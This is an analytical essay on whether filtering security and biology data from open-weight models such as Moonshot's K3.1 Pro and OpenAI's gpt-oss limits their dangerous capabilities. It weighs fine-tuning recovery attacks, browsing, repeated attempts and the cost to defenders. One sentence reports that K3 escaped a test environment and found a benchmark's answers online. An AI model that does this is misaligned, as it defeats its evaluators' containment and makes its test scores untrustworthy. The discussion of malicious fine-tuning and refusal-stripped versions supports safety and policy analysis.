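Even the 9.5-point difference may be partly luck. The four scores fit a test of 21 tasks of which the models solved 7, 17, 18 and 19. The test could also have a multiple of 21 tasks. But if it has 21, the model solved only two fewer tasks after the removal, and a second run of the experiment could easily show no difference. The rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro is much too large to dismiss as luck.

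The timing of the removal probably limited its effect. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, whose pretraining was already over, so the new model started with whatever security knowledge K3 had. Rathi and Radford found that filtering is much less effective when it starts late. The experiment therefore tests the effect of withholding further security training, and provides little evidence of how a model of this size would turn out if a developer filtered its data from the start.

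So much of the improvement probably survived because the filter missed some of the security data or because practice at ordinary programming taught the model most of what it needed. Maier favours the second explanation, and the tasks make it plausible. They supply the source code and a hint, so the model needs few other facts. It still has to read unfamiliar code, work out how that code behaves with unexpected input, write a program, run it and correct it when it fails, as programmers do when they debug.

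If K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score after Moonshot had removed the security data it could find, a lack of advanced offensive answers in the training data can't have been a lasting obstacle to writing exploits. The Decoder suggested that this lack explained why K3 was good at programming but poor at exploits, which may have been true of K3.

An 81% score on this test doesn't show that K3.1 Pro matches the best closed models. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never took full control in ExploitBench, the harder public test that the British and American institutes used. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the institutes' simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. Moonshot places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

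Moonshot bases its release policy on that comparison and avoids publishing weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. This policy allows the release of more dangerous models as the frontier moves. It also compares models' abilities but not access to them, even though closed models have outer safeguards that downloaded copies of K3.1 Pro lack.

### An attacker who can add to the model

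For private records, an attacker with the weights is close to the worst case, and a DP guarantee holds even then. The worst case for a capability goes further, because the attacker can also train the model on new tasks, connect it to a search engine and programming tools, or combine it with other models. The rule to assume full access still holds, but "full access" has to include everything the attacker can add.

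OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose pretraining data it had filtered to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to try to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in two areas.

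- In biology, they put together tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while it worked on them.
- In cybersecurity, they trained the model in a programming environment to solve capture-the-flag challenges. These are security exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, so a program can check the answer.

The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of capability in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

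The findings apply to the models of August 2025, and an attacker who repeated the experiment today could start from a much stronger one. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A conclusion that a model adds little to what others already offer also depends on which models were available at the time, so it can't be carried over to a new release.

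The biology experiment matters for filtering because the model could look up what it had never been taught. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could answer questions about a dangerous subject when someone pasted in the relevant abstract. A model with a browser can find the abstract itself, and reinforcement learning can make it better at searching and at using what it finds. A filter then withholds only what the model can't find online or can't understand, which may be very little for published research.

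It is hard to tell from the comparison with o3 how much browsing helped the attackers of gpt-oss, because the comparison reflects the original model, the fine-tuning and the browser together. But current models seem to search with little prompting. According to Constantin, K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 and found a benchmark's answers online. The developer of a closed model can restrict which sites it visits, but whoever runs an open-weight model chooses its tools.

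The cybersecurity experiment removes a different obstacle, the need for good training text. A model can learn to solve capture-the-flag challenges without any text that explains the solutions, because the environment rewards it whenever it finds the hidden string. Biology has no equally easy check, since testing laboratory instructions takes a laboratory. An attacker therefore has to reward the model for answers that merely look right to an expert or another model.

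No one has yet published a test of Moonshot's removal like OpenAI's. The weights of K3.1 Pro have been public since early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). On 30 November, Local Model Watch (2026), a Japanese website that follows open models, listed an unconfirmed third-party version with restrictions removed. That isn't evidence that anyone has restored the missing ability, because removing refusals leaves a model's knowledge unchanged. There seems to be no public measurement of how much fine-tuning would close the 9.5-point gap.

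This attack is more expensive than those on research models because the model is larger. Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, they would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips before any training began, while the heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used two. But an attacker may not bother if the model can already do most of what they want, and in that case the cost of recovery is little evidence of how well the safeguard works.

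### Many answers and many attempts

A privacy guarantee has to cover everything the attacker learns from all the model's answers. Glukhov and colleagues apply this idea to hazardous knowledge, but their version requires a question with a correct answer that someone can write down in advance. A request for an exploit may have many correct answers, and perhaps nobody knows any of them until the model finds one.

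Adding up the leakage is even harder when nearly every part of the task is an ordinary request. A monitor could reasonably detect a user whose questions keep returning to a rare virus, but if it counted every question that might help someone write an exploit, it would count most of what a programmer asks in a working day.

It is more practical to count attempts. An attacker can run an exploit and see at once whether it works, so one success is enough and failures cost only computing time. Moonshot's test allowed three attempts per task. Suppose all its tasks were equally hard and each attempt had the same independent chance p of success. Then the scores would follow from

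1 − (1 − p)³

This gives the unfiltered model's 90.5% when p is about 54%, and the released model's 81% when p is about 42%. With ten attempts, both models would solve more than 99% of the tasks.

This calculation exaggerates how quickly the gap would close, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the released model may never solve some of them, however often it tries. It still shows why a lower success rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. A developer would learn more from the cost of each success, or from a list of tasks that the unfiltered model solves and the filtered one never does.

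A failed attempt at a laboratory technique can use up weeks of work and scarce materials, and the person may not be able to tell which of the model's instructions was wrong. A filter that makes a model's answers less reliable can therefore give more protection in biology than in cybersecurity, even if the drop in accuracy is the same.

### Where absence is possible

It is clearly better for a model to lack a record such as a phone number than to contain it and suppress it. A capability, however, can be partly absent, and how fully a developer can keep it out of a model depends on the subject.

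Knowledge about biological threats suits removal fairly well. Many experimental details are arbitrary, like phone numbers, because the only way to know them is to have read or tried them. They also appear in a small part of the training data, and few other tasks depend on them. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering hardly changed general ability.

The ability to write exploits is hard to separate from the ability to program. A model can work out much of what it needs from the code it is given, its knowledge comes from the same repositories and manuals that teach programming, and it uses the same reasoning to fix a program as to break one. Any training that makes a model a better programmer is therefore likely to make it better at writing exploits. To keep K3.1 Pro at K3's level of exploit writing, Moonshot might have had to give up much of the programming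 improvement it wanted.

This contrast isn't absolute. Cybersecurity includes facts, such as the details of a particular flaw, and a developer could filter those out, but these facts go out of date and a user can often supply them. Biology also includes skills, such as working out why an experiment failed. Chemistry probably lies between the two, because a model can derive some dangerous facts from school material.

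As models improve, removal may become less effective for biology too. The 6.9-billion-weight models in *Deep Ignorance* had little ability to reason their way to a missing fact or to look for it over a long task. A stronger model might fill more of the gaps in its knowledge. This remains a guess, because nobody has published an experiment that filters biology from the start of training in a model as capable as K3.1 Pro.

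Suppression has an advantage over removal for skills but not for records, because refusals can be trained to depend on who is asking, though this may not always work. Many people need a model that can analyze software flaws, but nobody needs one to recite a stranger's phone number.

### Who loses when knowledge is removed

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot defends open weights by arguing that they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. These organisations need much the same skills as an attacker, because they have to find a flaw before fixing it, and security testers often write an exploit to show that a flaw is serious. A filter that removes these skills from a model therefore makes it less useful to defenders as well as attackers.

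Attackers and defenders don't lose equally. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can switch to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test. A defender may have less choice. A hospital, for example, may be allowed to use only an approved model on its own computers. Filtering one open-weight model therefore does the most good if other developers filter theirs too.

The same difficulty arises in lawmaking. AsiaOne reports that China proposed export controls in October 2026 that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. This distinction is sensible because defenders need to discover vulnerabilities but have little use for new malware. A data filter can't easily make the same distinction, because much of the same training data contributes to both abilities.

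Removing a capability from a public model affects fewer legitimate users in biology than in computer security, and those users are easier to identify. A vaccine researcher who needs help with the removed laboratory technique usually works for a university or company that can vouch for them, and most users lose nothing when the technique is removed. Nearly every programmer has some legitimate use for security knowledge, and many of the volunteers who maintain widely used software have no employer to confirm what they do.

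One reply is to train a less restricted version for vetted users. Anthropic does something similar with Mythos, although its public model has the same weights and relies on safeguards outside the model. A developer could produce both versions in a single training run by using the removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested. Moonshot has already trained K3.1 Pro without the removal, and could in principle offer that version to approved security teams through its own service while publishing only the filtered weights.

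The benefit of a fuller version depends on how much the filter removed. If Moonshot's two versions differ by only two tasks in 21, defenders would gain little from using the fuller one instead of the public one. In biology, where filtering can have a larger effect, a separate version would be more useful to the researchers who qualify for it.

Vetting requires the company to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, and it will make mistakes, rejecting some legitimate researchers and admitting some impostors. The company also has to protect the fuller version, because a thief who copied those weights would have everything the filter kept out of the public model. And it has to keep that version on its own servers, so it doesn't help a hospital that chose an open-weight model because it can't send its code to another company.
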